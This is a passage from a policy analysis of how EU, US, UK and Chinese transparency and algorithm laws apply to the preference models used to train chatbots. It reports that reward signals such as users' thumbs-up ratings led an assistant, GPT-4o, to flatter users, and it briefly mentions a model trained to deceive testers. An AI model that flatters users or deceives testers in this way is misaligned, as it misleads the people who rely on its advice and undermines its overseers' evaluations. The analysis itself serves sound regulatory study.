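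For an assistant trained on preference data, a complete answer has to mention the preferences, regardless of whether the engineers used a separate preference model, an AI grader or direct preference optimisation. The wording fits less well when a preference model is used at serving time. Annex XI covers the general-purpose model, and a preference model that returns only a number is not one. A company that trained its assistant without preference data, then used a preference model to pick among finished drafts, could truthfully leave the preference model out of its account of the training, although users would see only the winning drafts. For models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones, companies must also document alignment and fine-tuning and, where applicable, "how software components build or feed into each other". A preference model that ranks drafts seems to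 belong in that description.

Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* includes a form for companies to fill in. The form recommends 400 words on the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and 200 on how and why the company made its main design choices. The sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and is then "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes through the data, to align it with human values and make it more useful.

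A regulator would learn from that answer that the company used preferences, but not whose they were, what the annotators were told or how much the preferences counted. OpenAI could probably have given the same answer before and after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because it traced the model's flattery to the balance between several reward signals. The form also covers "the relevance of different parameters". A regulator could read this as including how much each signal counts, although in machine learning "parameters" usually means the numbers inside a model.

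Other entries on the form fill some of the gaps. A company should describe the methods and resources it used to annotate data, and how it looked for biases. It should also update the form when something relevant changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. An investigator could then compare what a company wrote before and after an update that caused its assistant to flatter people.

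### Who may read the answer

Companies give the description of what a model optimises for to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities, but only on request. The AI Office has to state a legal basis and a purpose, and limit its request to what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, and everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it, but they don't have to.

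Businesses that build on a model get a different set of information, listed in the AI Act's *Annex XII*. It includes the type and source of the training data, but not what the model optimises for. Suppose a charity builds a support service for lonely people on a company's model. The charity can find out how long a message the model accepts, but the Act doesn't expressly entitle it to learn that training rewarded agreement with the user. If the company has signed the Code, it has promised to provide additional information that the charity needs to understand the model's limitations, normally within 14 days of a request. A tendency to flatter lonely people is surely a limitation, but the charity would need to suspect that tendency to know to ask about it.

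For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter adds a specification of intended behaviour. Signatories send the AI Office this in a report, without being asked, around the time they launch such a model. The specification includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse to help, and its system prompt. Signatories publish at most a summarised version of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

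A specification describes how the company wants the model to behave, which may differ from what the training rewarded. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, its published specification already included a rule against sycophancy. A regulator with only the specification would have been reassured, but one who also had a list of the reward signals could have asked why the company had added users' thumbs-up clicks and what it had done to stop them rewarding flattery.

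### The public summary of training content

The only part of Article 53 that produces a public document about training is the summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies to every stage of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning". Preference data therefore belongs in the summary, but it is spread over several sections:

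| Kind of preference data | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Users' conversations and ratings | Whether it trained on user interactions, and a general description of the services that collected the data |
| Judgments by AI graders | Whether it trained on AI-generated data, and which models produced the data |
| Comparisons from annotators it commissioned | A description in its own words |
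| Private sets of comparisons bought from another business | Often only whether it obtained such data; otherwise a general description |

The template expressly includes data that people generate "through reinforcement learning", so a company that uses a separate preference model would find it hard to argue that annotators' comparisons are not training content. The company could point out that the comparisons train the preference model and that the assistant learns only from that model's scores. But if the company used direct preference optimisation, the same comparisons would train the assistant itself, and it would be odd for the public to learn about them only in that case.

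Even a complete summary gives much more detail about where data came from than about what the model learned from it. The woman with the café plan could learn that the company trained on user interactions, but not whether that meant her ratings, her conversations or both. She would not learn how much weight the ratings had, since the European Commission deliberately left out the exact mix of sources and "the precise manner" in which companies train their models. It cited trade secrets, and the summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The mandatory sections also exclude information that a company uses only while the model is running, unless the model learns from it. They therefore probably omit the user records behind a personalised preference model that ranks drafts at that stage.

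Many companies were slow to publish even this much. In spring 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries in the required form, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. By August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has included versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT among the models without a summary.

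OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. Its disclosures about the types and quantities of training data also apply to all later releases of the model. Companies must revise a summary when new data would change it materially, and otherwise every six months if they have trained further on data that requires an update. But a company that had already ticked the box for user interactions could start rewarding thumbs-up clicks in a later release without changing its answer.

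### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision.

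The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it also applies when a human takes the decision. If a recruiter looks at an assistant's ranking of applicants but makes up her own mind, Article 22 may not apply, but her employer might still owe the applicants an explanation under Article 86.

Most chatbots fall outside Article 86 of the EU AI Act because they are not high-risk systems. The article refers to a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system is on the list only if its provider intends it for one of those uses. The list includes software for selecting, assessing or managing workers, but not a chatbot that someone asks whether to leave their job, although the answer may matter more to that person than many appraisals. The European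 Commission classes chatbots as systems with a transparency risk. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but don't have to disclose what they trained the system to do.

An employer that ranks applicants with a general assistant can turn it into a high-risk system and take on its provider's duties. Applicants could then ask the employer for an explanation, but the employer would probably know very little about the assistant's training. The company behind the assistant must help the employer unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This exception leaves a gap much like the one that worried the CJEU in *SCHUFA*.

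### What applies now and what regulators have done

The Digital Omnibus's separate part on the AI Act became law in July 2026, while negotiations over the GDPR continued. It gave companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the new law left the rules on general-purpose models to take full effect that summer.

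| Duty | Who gets the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record what a model optimises for | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Inform businesses that build on a model | Those businesses | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Publish a summary of training content | The public | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Users | In force since 2 August 2026 |
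| Meet the requirements for listed high-risk uses | Mainly regulators and the businesses using the systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | Mainly regulators and the businesses using the systems | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It is less clear when people can start using their right under Article 86. That right applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it may have little effect before December 2027.

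The AI Office began to use its powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and contacted those that had not published a training summary.

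Cyber incidents then took up much of the regulators' attention, which is understandable when agents are breaking into computer systems. After OpenAI's agents had caused several incidents, a Commission spokesman warned in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these accounts mentions a fine, or a question about what a chatbot is optimised for, so nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can yet tell how well the duty in Annex XI works.

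The duty also depends heavily on the companies' honesty. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and say they want the EU to be able to verify them. A 400-word account of what a model optimises for is such a declaration. The AI Office could check it by demanding access to the model and evaluating it. Anyone may also complain to the AI Office about suspected breaches, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A user who thinks her chatbot flatters people could do so, but her complaint would not entitle her to see the documentation.

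### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. Serious breaches can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

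It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that ordinary conversations remain largely outside it. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not when she discusses whom to vote for. On that reading, advice about a café or a resignation also falls outside the designation, unless ChatGPT searches the web for it.

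Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law may reach further. OpenAI has to assess risks from the design of its service and its "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one of those systems. This seems plausible where the same trained assistant writes both search and chat answers. If training taught it to agree with people, it may also pick and summarise websites that agree with them, and OpenAI could hardly assess that risk without looking at the training. But the assessment would still have to start from a risk in search results, so the argument is weaker for conversations that involve no search.

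The category matters because the DSA's best-known transparency rule, Article 27, applies to online platforms. They must state in their terms the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or products to show and in what order. This includes the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines are not platforms in this sense, so OpenAI probably doesn't have to do this for ChatGPT. A 2019 regulation requires search engines to publish the main parameters of their rankings, but the Commission has proposed to repeal it.

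Calling ChatGPT a platform would have brought in the "main parameters" rule, but it might also have helped OpenAI avoid responsibility for what its assistant tells people. Stan points out that platforms are protected from liability because their users supply the content, and that treating a chatbot's answers the same way would imply that somebody else wrote them. Grok is in a different position because it is built into the social network X. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion for ChatGPT would have been different if it too had been part of a social network (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

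Other duties clearly apply to very large search engines. Each year they must assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, minors and users' mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. They must later publish the results, but may remove confidential information. The Commission can also require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. That could amount to telling a regulator what the system optimises for, and it is more thorough than the form of disclosure under the AI Act because it includes the tests.

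Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. A similar request to OpenAI might reveal how the company weighs user approval, if the researchers could connect the request to a risk within the designated service. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is of limited use when most answers are private. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

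### What platforms have told their readers

Platforms' descriptions of their feeds show what a similar rule for chatbots might produce. TikTok lists users' interactions, information about the video, and settings such as language and country as factors in its recommendations, and says that finishing a long video counts for more than being in the same country as its creator. In June 2023 Meta published 22 "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram, with examples of the signals behind each ranking. Readers can learn from these descriptions that watching something to the end will bring them more of it, but usually not how much more.

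Twitter, now X, went further in 2023 and published part of its code and the numbers it used to score posts. Its software estimated how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369. A calm post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. A provocative post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply would score 0.025 + 0.54 = 0.565, about three times as much, although half as many people would like it.

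Twitter gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. According to a note accompanying the code, engineers had first chosen the weights so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally on average, and replies are much rarer than likes. They later adjusted the weights to improve the platform's own metrics. The ratio therefore does not show that Twitter valued argument 27 times as much as approval. The weights could change again at any time, and outsiders could not easily check that the live system used them. Even so, critics could use them to calculate which posts would gain, which they could not have done with a list of factors.

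The weights matter just as much for chatbots. In the invented example about the GPT-4o update, giving users' ratings more weight was enough to change the reply from a list of the café's risks to praise. A company that listed "accuracy, safety and user feedback" as its main parameters would have published the same words before and after the change.

### A feed score and a preference score compared

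A feed's ranking score and a preference score both put options in order, and users normally see neither of them. They differ in several ways that affect what a company could usefully disclose:

| | Feed-ranking score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the score | A post, for a particular user | An answer to a prompt, usually for no particular user |
| What it estimates | What the user will do, such as reply or keep watching | Which answer a judge would favour |
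| Whose data it comes from | The platform's users | Annotators, users or an AI grader |
| When software computes it | Whenever the user opens the feed | Mostly during training, sometimes while the user waits |
| Who wrote the options | Mostly other people | The company's own assistant |
| How qualities are balanced | Often through weights that engineers choose | Largely inside the model, through learning from comparisons |

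Twitter could publish the weight of a reply because someone had typed it into the code. A preference model is harder to describe because it learns what to reward from annotators' choices. If annotators tended to choose warm answers, the model learned to score them higher, and its makers may not know by how much until they test it. A company that combines several reward signals can publish the weights between them, but "main parameters" in Twitter's sense would not cover what each signal had learned to reward.

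Authorship is a reason to expect more from chatbot companies than from platforms. A platform can at least say that it only arranged what other people had written, whereas a chatbot company trained the assistant that wrote the praise for the café and may also have chosen that draft over another.

Another DSA rule, Article 38, is a poor fit for preference models. It requires very large services to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, such as a feed in order of time. For a personalised preference model, this option would be useful because the woman with the café plan could turn off scoring based on her past behaviour. An ordinary preference model doesn't profile her, so the option would change nothing, and the model may still favour flattering answers. To avoid that, she would need an assistant trained to a different standard, which costs a company far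 more to provide than a chronological feed.

The timing of the scores limits what a company can show an individual. A platform that ranks posts when someone opens the app could record the main reasons for each choice and display them beside the post. A chatbot company could do the same for drafts it ranks while answering a user, but training leaves no such record for an individual conversation. In one respect, however, outsiders can study an ordinary assistant more easily than a feed. Two people's feeds differ because their histories differ, but a researcher can send a chatbot the same question about a café a thousand times and count how often it mentions the risks.

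## Algorithmic accountability laws outside the European Union

Most laws on algorithms outside the EU apply only when a company uses software for a listed purpose, such as hiring or lending. For a chatbot's preference model, a law's scope matters more than its strictness, because even a strict law of this kind can miss the model entirely, while a modest law that applies to anyone who trains a generative model may reach it.

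### California's list of significant decisions

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. To be covered, the technology must process personal information and "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The business must also use it for a significant decision, meaning one that results in "the provision or denial" of financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare (definitions quoted in Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*).

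Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a café, and it ranks several draft answers while she waits. No human is involved under the rules, which count a reviewer only if she can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The woman's question is personal information if the company can link it to her. But the company neither gives her a loan nor refuses her one, whichever draft ranks first. The company also makes no employment decision when a man asks the chatbot whether to leave his job, because he makes that decision himself.

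The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier drafts came closer to covering chatbots. They included decisions about "access to" the listed services, which Francis and Gluck think could have covered a navigation app directing someone to a hospital. A chatbot that told a man not to bother his doctor might also have counted. *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also included scores that a human used as "a key factor" in a decision.

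More importantly for preference models, an earlier draft would have required businesses to assess the risks of using personal information to train some AI systems, in a clause that mentioned generative models. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed this language, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency said it narrowed the two main definitions "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and it may revisit both.

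In California, a business must also assess the risks before it processes sensitive personal information, including health information, even if it makes no automated decision. A company that trains a preference model on conversations about users' illnesses probably has to do this. So would a company that trained one to infer from a user's tone of voice whether they liked a spoken answer, because the rules also list training technology that profiles people by their voices. But these assessments weigh risks to privacy, so a company could complete one without examining whether its model rewards flattery. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full report, but the routine filing contains little more than the number of assessments and a certification.

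California's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's "personal preferences", so it covers personalised preference models, but the state attaches no separate duties to profiling. If California ever extended its rules on automated decisions to these models, its provision on explanations would suit them well. People can ask a business to explain the logic of a covered system, and a business that has used the system on someone more than four times in a year may answer with averages. A chatbot company could then tell a user which parts of her record most affected the answers she received over the year, without explaining hundreds of choices individually. It could leave out trade secrets, whereas in the EU a regulator or court would decide how much of them she could see.

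The rules protect some annotators more than they protect chatbot users. If software alone sets a Californian annotator's pay per task, based on how often she agrees with colleagues, that is a significant decision even if she is an independent contractor. But the clause on allocating work covers only employees, so a contractor who stops receiving tasks may have no claim unless the company has in effect ended her contract.

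### Colorado's exemption for chatbots

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027.

Its definition of automated decision-making technology is broader than California's. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings or other output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. The law firm ZwillGen notes that human review does not automatically exclude a decision, as it does in California. A personalised preference model might well meet this definition.

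But the act exempts technology that communicates with consumers to inform them, answer questions or make recommendations, on two conditions. Nobody may advertise, configure or intend it for a "consequential decision", meaning one about a person's access to things like employment, loans, insurance or healthcare. It must also have an acceptable use policy that forbids using its output in such decisions. Almost any consumer assistant can meet these conditions, and a company can meet the second by adding one sentence to its terms.

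A lawyer could argue that the exemption covers the assistant but not the preference model, which scores drafts and doesn't communicate with users. This argument would rarely help a user, because the act's duties apply only to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. An assistant's praise for a user's café, for example, doesn't determine whether a bank will lend to her. The act also excludes search, advertising and product recommendations from consequential decisions.

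The exemption does not apply when an employer configures an assistant to rank 200 applicants. The employer must notify the applicants beforehand and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the decision and the part the software played. The rejected applicant can then ask what types of personal data the software used and where they came from. She can also demand the correction of factual errors, but not of a score, and have a human reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable".

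The company behind the assistant also has duties if it marketed or configured the product for this purpose. It must tell the employer about known limitations and the categories of data used in training. Those categories seem to include preference data, even if the company deleted the preference model before launch. A company that knowingly supplies a preference model as a component of the ranking software may itself count as a developer. Employers must also receive notice of updates that are likely to change the output materially. So if a new round of preference training made the assistant favour confident applicants, the employer should be told of the change, though perhaps not the reason for it.

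A lawsuit may delay these duties. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued over the earlier law in April 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended as a result, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the case could also delay the new act.

The attorney general published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for twelve months to comply and a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. The attorney general has promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*,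 the privacy group EPIC notes that only he can enforce the act, because residents have no right to sue under it.

### What New York City's audits produced

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The law covers "any computational process" derived from machine learning or similar methods that issues a simplified output, such as a score, and substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. A preference model's score is a simplified output, but in a chatbot it has nothing to do with hiring.

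The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The employer publishes a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio. This method wouldn't detect flattery, because a chatbot that praised every business plan would praise men and women at the same rate and get a ratio of 1.

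Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that a tool was in use. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have had no such tool or decided that theirs did not assist recruiters substantially enough for the law to apply. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders couldn't distinguish these cases from violations.

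In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies. Officials struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that officials handled complaints inconsistently and checked employers' bias audits poorly. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

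A law that required audits of preference models only where they "substantially" affect answers would probably fail in the same way. Each company would decide privately whether its model met the test, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had decided correctly. Anyone can check, however, whether a company offers a chatbot to the public.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that has not passed, has the wording that would fit a preference model best. It counts almost any software as an automated decision system if the result of its computation "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". This definition requires neither personal data nor a decision about an individual, so it would include a preference model.

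Companies would still only have to assess the system if it was meant for a "critical decision" or they expected someone to use it for one. Such a decision must have a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a consumer's life relating to the cost or availability of things like healthcare, financial services or employment. The list includes self-employment, so the woman could argue that her café counts. But the chatbot's praise doesn't make self-employment any more or less available to her. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would write the rules, could add other services but could not remove the requirement that a decision affect access.

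If the bill did apply, a company would have to record "what is deemed successful performance", how it labelled its data, and how representative the data were. For a preference model, that means writing down what counts as a good answer and whose judgment decided it. Large companies would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a yearly summary, part of which would go into a public database.

None of this is likely to happen soon. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the Senate bill since its introduction in June 2025, and the House version went to a committee that September. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. A new Congress could reintroduce the bill, but the FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

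### Laws triggered by training

California's AB 2013, a law on training data in force since January 2026, applies much more readily to preference models because it covers anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whatever people use it for. Developers must publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop the system, including their sources, their approximate size and how they serve the system's purpose. The law counts fine-tuning as training. For labeled datasets, developers must also describe the types of labels.

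Annotators' comparisons are labelled data. A company probably has to include them even if it used them only to train a separate preference model, because it used that model to develop the assistant.

The woman with the café plan might therefore learn from a company's website that it used people's comparisons to make its assistant more helpful, but she would not learn what instructions the annotators had or how much weight approval had relative to accuracy. The company could disclose only that its labels took the form "A is better than B". Like the EU's summary of training content, this law gives the public more information about the data than about what the assistant learned from them. xAI has challenged the law in court.

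Frontier-model laws apply to the most powerful models. California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, through events such as a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. New York's similar RAISE Act applies from January 2027.

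These laws cover companies that almost certainly use preference data, but the documents they require focus on catastrophic risks. A developer might mention its preference model in them if the model had taught the assistant to deceive its testers. It would have little reason to mention flattery that made a million users slightly overconfident, because that harm is not a single catastrophic event.

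### Chatbot laws and engagement

State laws on companion chatbots come closer to regulating the behaviour that preference models can produce. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include some general assistants. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise believe they are talking to a person, have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and remind children to take breaks.

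The first version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging more engagement or use, and to submit to regular third-party audits. Chai Research's scoring models, which selected replies that kept people talking, would have been an obvious target. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

Washington State's HB 2225, which applies from January 2027, requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative ways of keeping children engaged, such as excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use. An operator that trains on thumbs-up clicks would be wise to check whether its preference model rewards such praise. But the law doesn't require the operator to publish the result or disclose what it trained the chatbot to do, and its protection against manipulation doesn't extend to adults.

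Colorado passed a chatbot law, HB 26-1263, in 2026, and the attorney general is writing rules for it together with those on automated decisions. EPIC and two other consumer groups want stronger rules under both laws. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups want the attorney general to reconsider, partly because of possible conflicts with existing laws.

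A clear advantage of a ban on engagement-seeking design over a duty to explain answers is that a company must change the chatbot's behaviour even if no user complains. But the ban is harder to enforce, because chatbots also praise people who deserve it. To show that praise was meant to prolong use, an investigator would need to know what the company had rewarded in training.

### Voluntary auditors and federal pressure on the states

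The newest promise of outside audits in the United States comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026 and which is a set of voluntary commitments, not a statute. Reuters (December 2026) reports in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

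The companies are supposed to choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards. Whether the auditors examine preference models will depend on those standards. If the standards cover the incentives that training creates, auditors could ask why a company added user ratings as a reward, which was the question that mattered in the GPT-4o episode. If they focus on security and dangerous capabilities, an auditor could approve a company's controls without seeing any preference data. The accord is also voluntary, so users have no legal claim to the audits or their results.

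The federal government is trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 criticised laws against "algorithmic discrimination". The proposal named Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed. EPIC reports that Colorado's Governor Polis had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

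An act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal rule can override a state law, but an executive order cannot. Federal pressure still gives states a reason to choose modest duties. A requirement to publish what a company optimises for may be easier to defend politically than a ban on certain outputs, because the company still decides what its chatbot says.

### Britain and China

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, companies may make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

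The UK's test for when transparency duties apply is almost the same as the EU's, so the choice between two drafts about a café would probably not trigger them there either. British users also have less case law to rely on. The CJEU decided both *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after Brexit, so British courts may consider these rulings but do not have to follow them. If Parliament approves, the government can specify by regulation which decisions count as significant, so it could cover some chatbot answers, such as advice to people in debt, without a new act.

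China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover preference models more directly than any of the American laws. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company that labels data while developing its system must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train its annotators and check samples of their work. During an inspection, officials can require it to explain those rules, the source, scale and type of its training data, and how its algorithms work.

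Annotators who compare two answers are labelling data, so their instructions for judging the answers are almost certainly labelling rules. An official who read those instructions could learn whether the company told annotators to prefer a warm answer to an accurate one. This would be possible even if the company had no separate preference model, and nobody would have to show that an answer affected a particular user. But annotators may prefer flattery without being told to, so the instructions do not fully describe how they judge answers.

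The public gets none of this information, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The measures also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". An inspector may therefore care more about whether the labelling rules penalise dissent than whether they reward flattery. A democracy could give its regulator the same power to ask about labelling rules for a different purpose, but it would need to limit how the regulator used the answers.

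The last column of the table concerns a preference model behind an ordinary consumer assistant, not an employer's use of that assistant to rank applicants.

| Law or commitment | Trigger | Main duty | Who gets the information | Does it reach the preference model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's automated decision rules | A significant decision without human involvement | Notice, opt-out and access to the logic | The person concerned | Very unlikely |
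| California's risk assessments | Listed uses of personal data, including sensitive data | Weigh privacy risks against benefits | State officials, on demand | Probably, if it trains on health conversations |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Material influence on a consequential decision | Notice, and a description after an adverse outcome | The person concerned, and businesses using the system | Very unlikely |
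| New York City's Local Law 144 | A tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion | Bias audit and notice | Applicants and the public | No |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (bill) | A critical decision | Impact assessment | The FTC, with a limited public database | Unlikely, even if Congress passes it |
| California's AB 2013 | Offering generative AI to Californians | Summary of training data | The public | Probably reaches the preference data, but not the weight of approval |
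| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Training a very powerful model | Safety framework and incident reports | The public and state officials | Only if it contributes to a catastrophic risk |
| California's and Washington's chatbot laws | Offering a companion chatbot | Safeguards, and in Washington limits on manipulating children | Mainly users | Indirectly, through the chatbot's behaviour |
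| White House accord | A company's voluntary promise | Safety team and outside auditor | Not yet clear | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information and a right to contest | The person concerned | Unlikely, except in serious personalised cases |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public | Labelling rules, and an explanation during inspections | Government officials | Almost certainly, through the instructions to annotators |

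## What a disclosure would contain

Chinese officials can ask a company for its labelling rules, and Californians can read a summary of its training data. A legislator who wanted people to understand preference models would have to decide what else companies should disclose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists details of this kind of training that could indicate risks, and recommends that companies share them with the public, auditors or both when the stakes are high. The FTC asked OpenAI for similar details in 2023, but only after problems with ChatGPT had appeared.

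The table arranges eight possible items roughly from least to most revealing.

| Item | What a reader learns | What stays hidden | Who could use it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended behaviour | How the company wants the assistant to act | What training rewarded | Users and journalists |
| Instructions and rubrics | What graders had to look for | What they chose in practice | Regulators and critics |
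| Annotators and their disagreements | Whose judgments counted | What those people preferred | Regulators and campaign groups |
| Statistics or samples of preference data | Which kinds of answer won | How strongly training used those wins | Researchers |
| Reward components and their weights | How the company balanced its aims | What each component had learned to favour | Regulators and competitors |
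| Test results for the preference model | How it scores the cases in the test | Anything nobody tested | Auditors and business customers |
| Query access | How it scores any answer | Where its tastes came from | Researchers and auditors |
| The preference model's own weights | How it computes its scores | Whose choices it learned from, and how the company used it | Specialists and competitors |

### Published rules of behaviour

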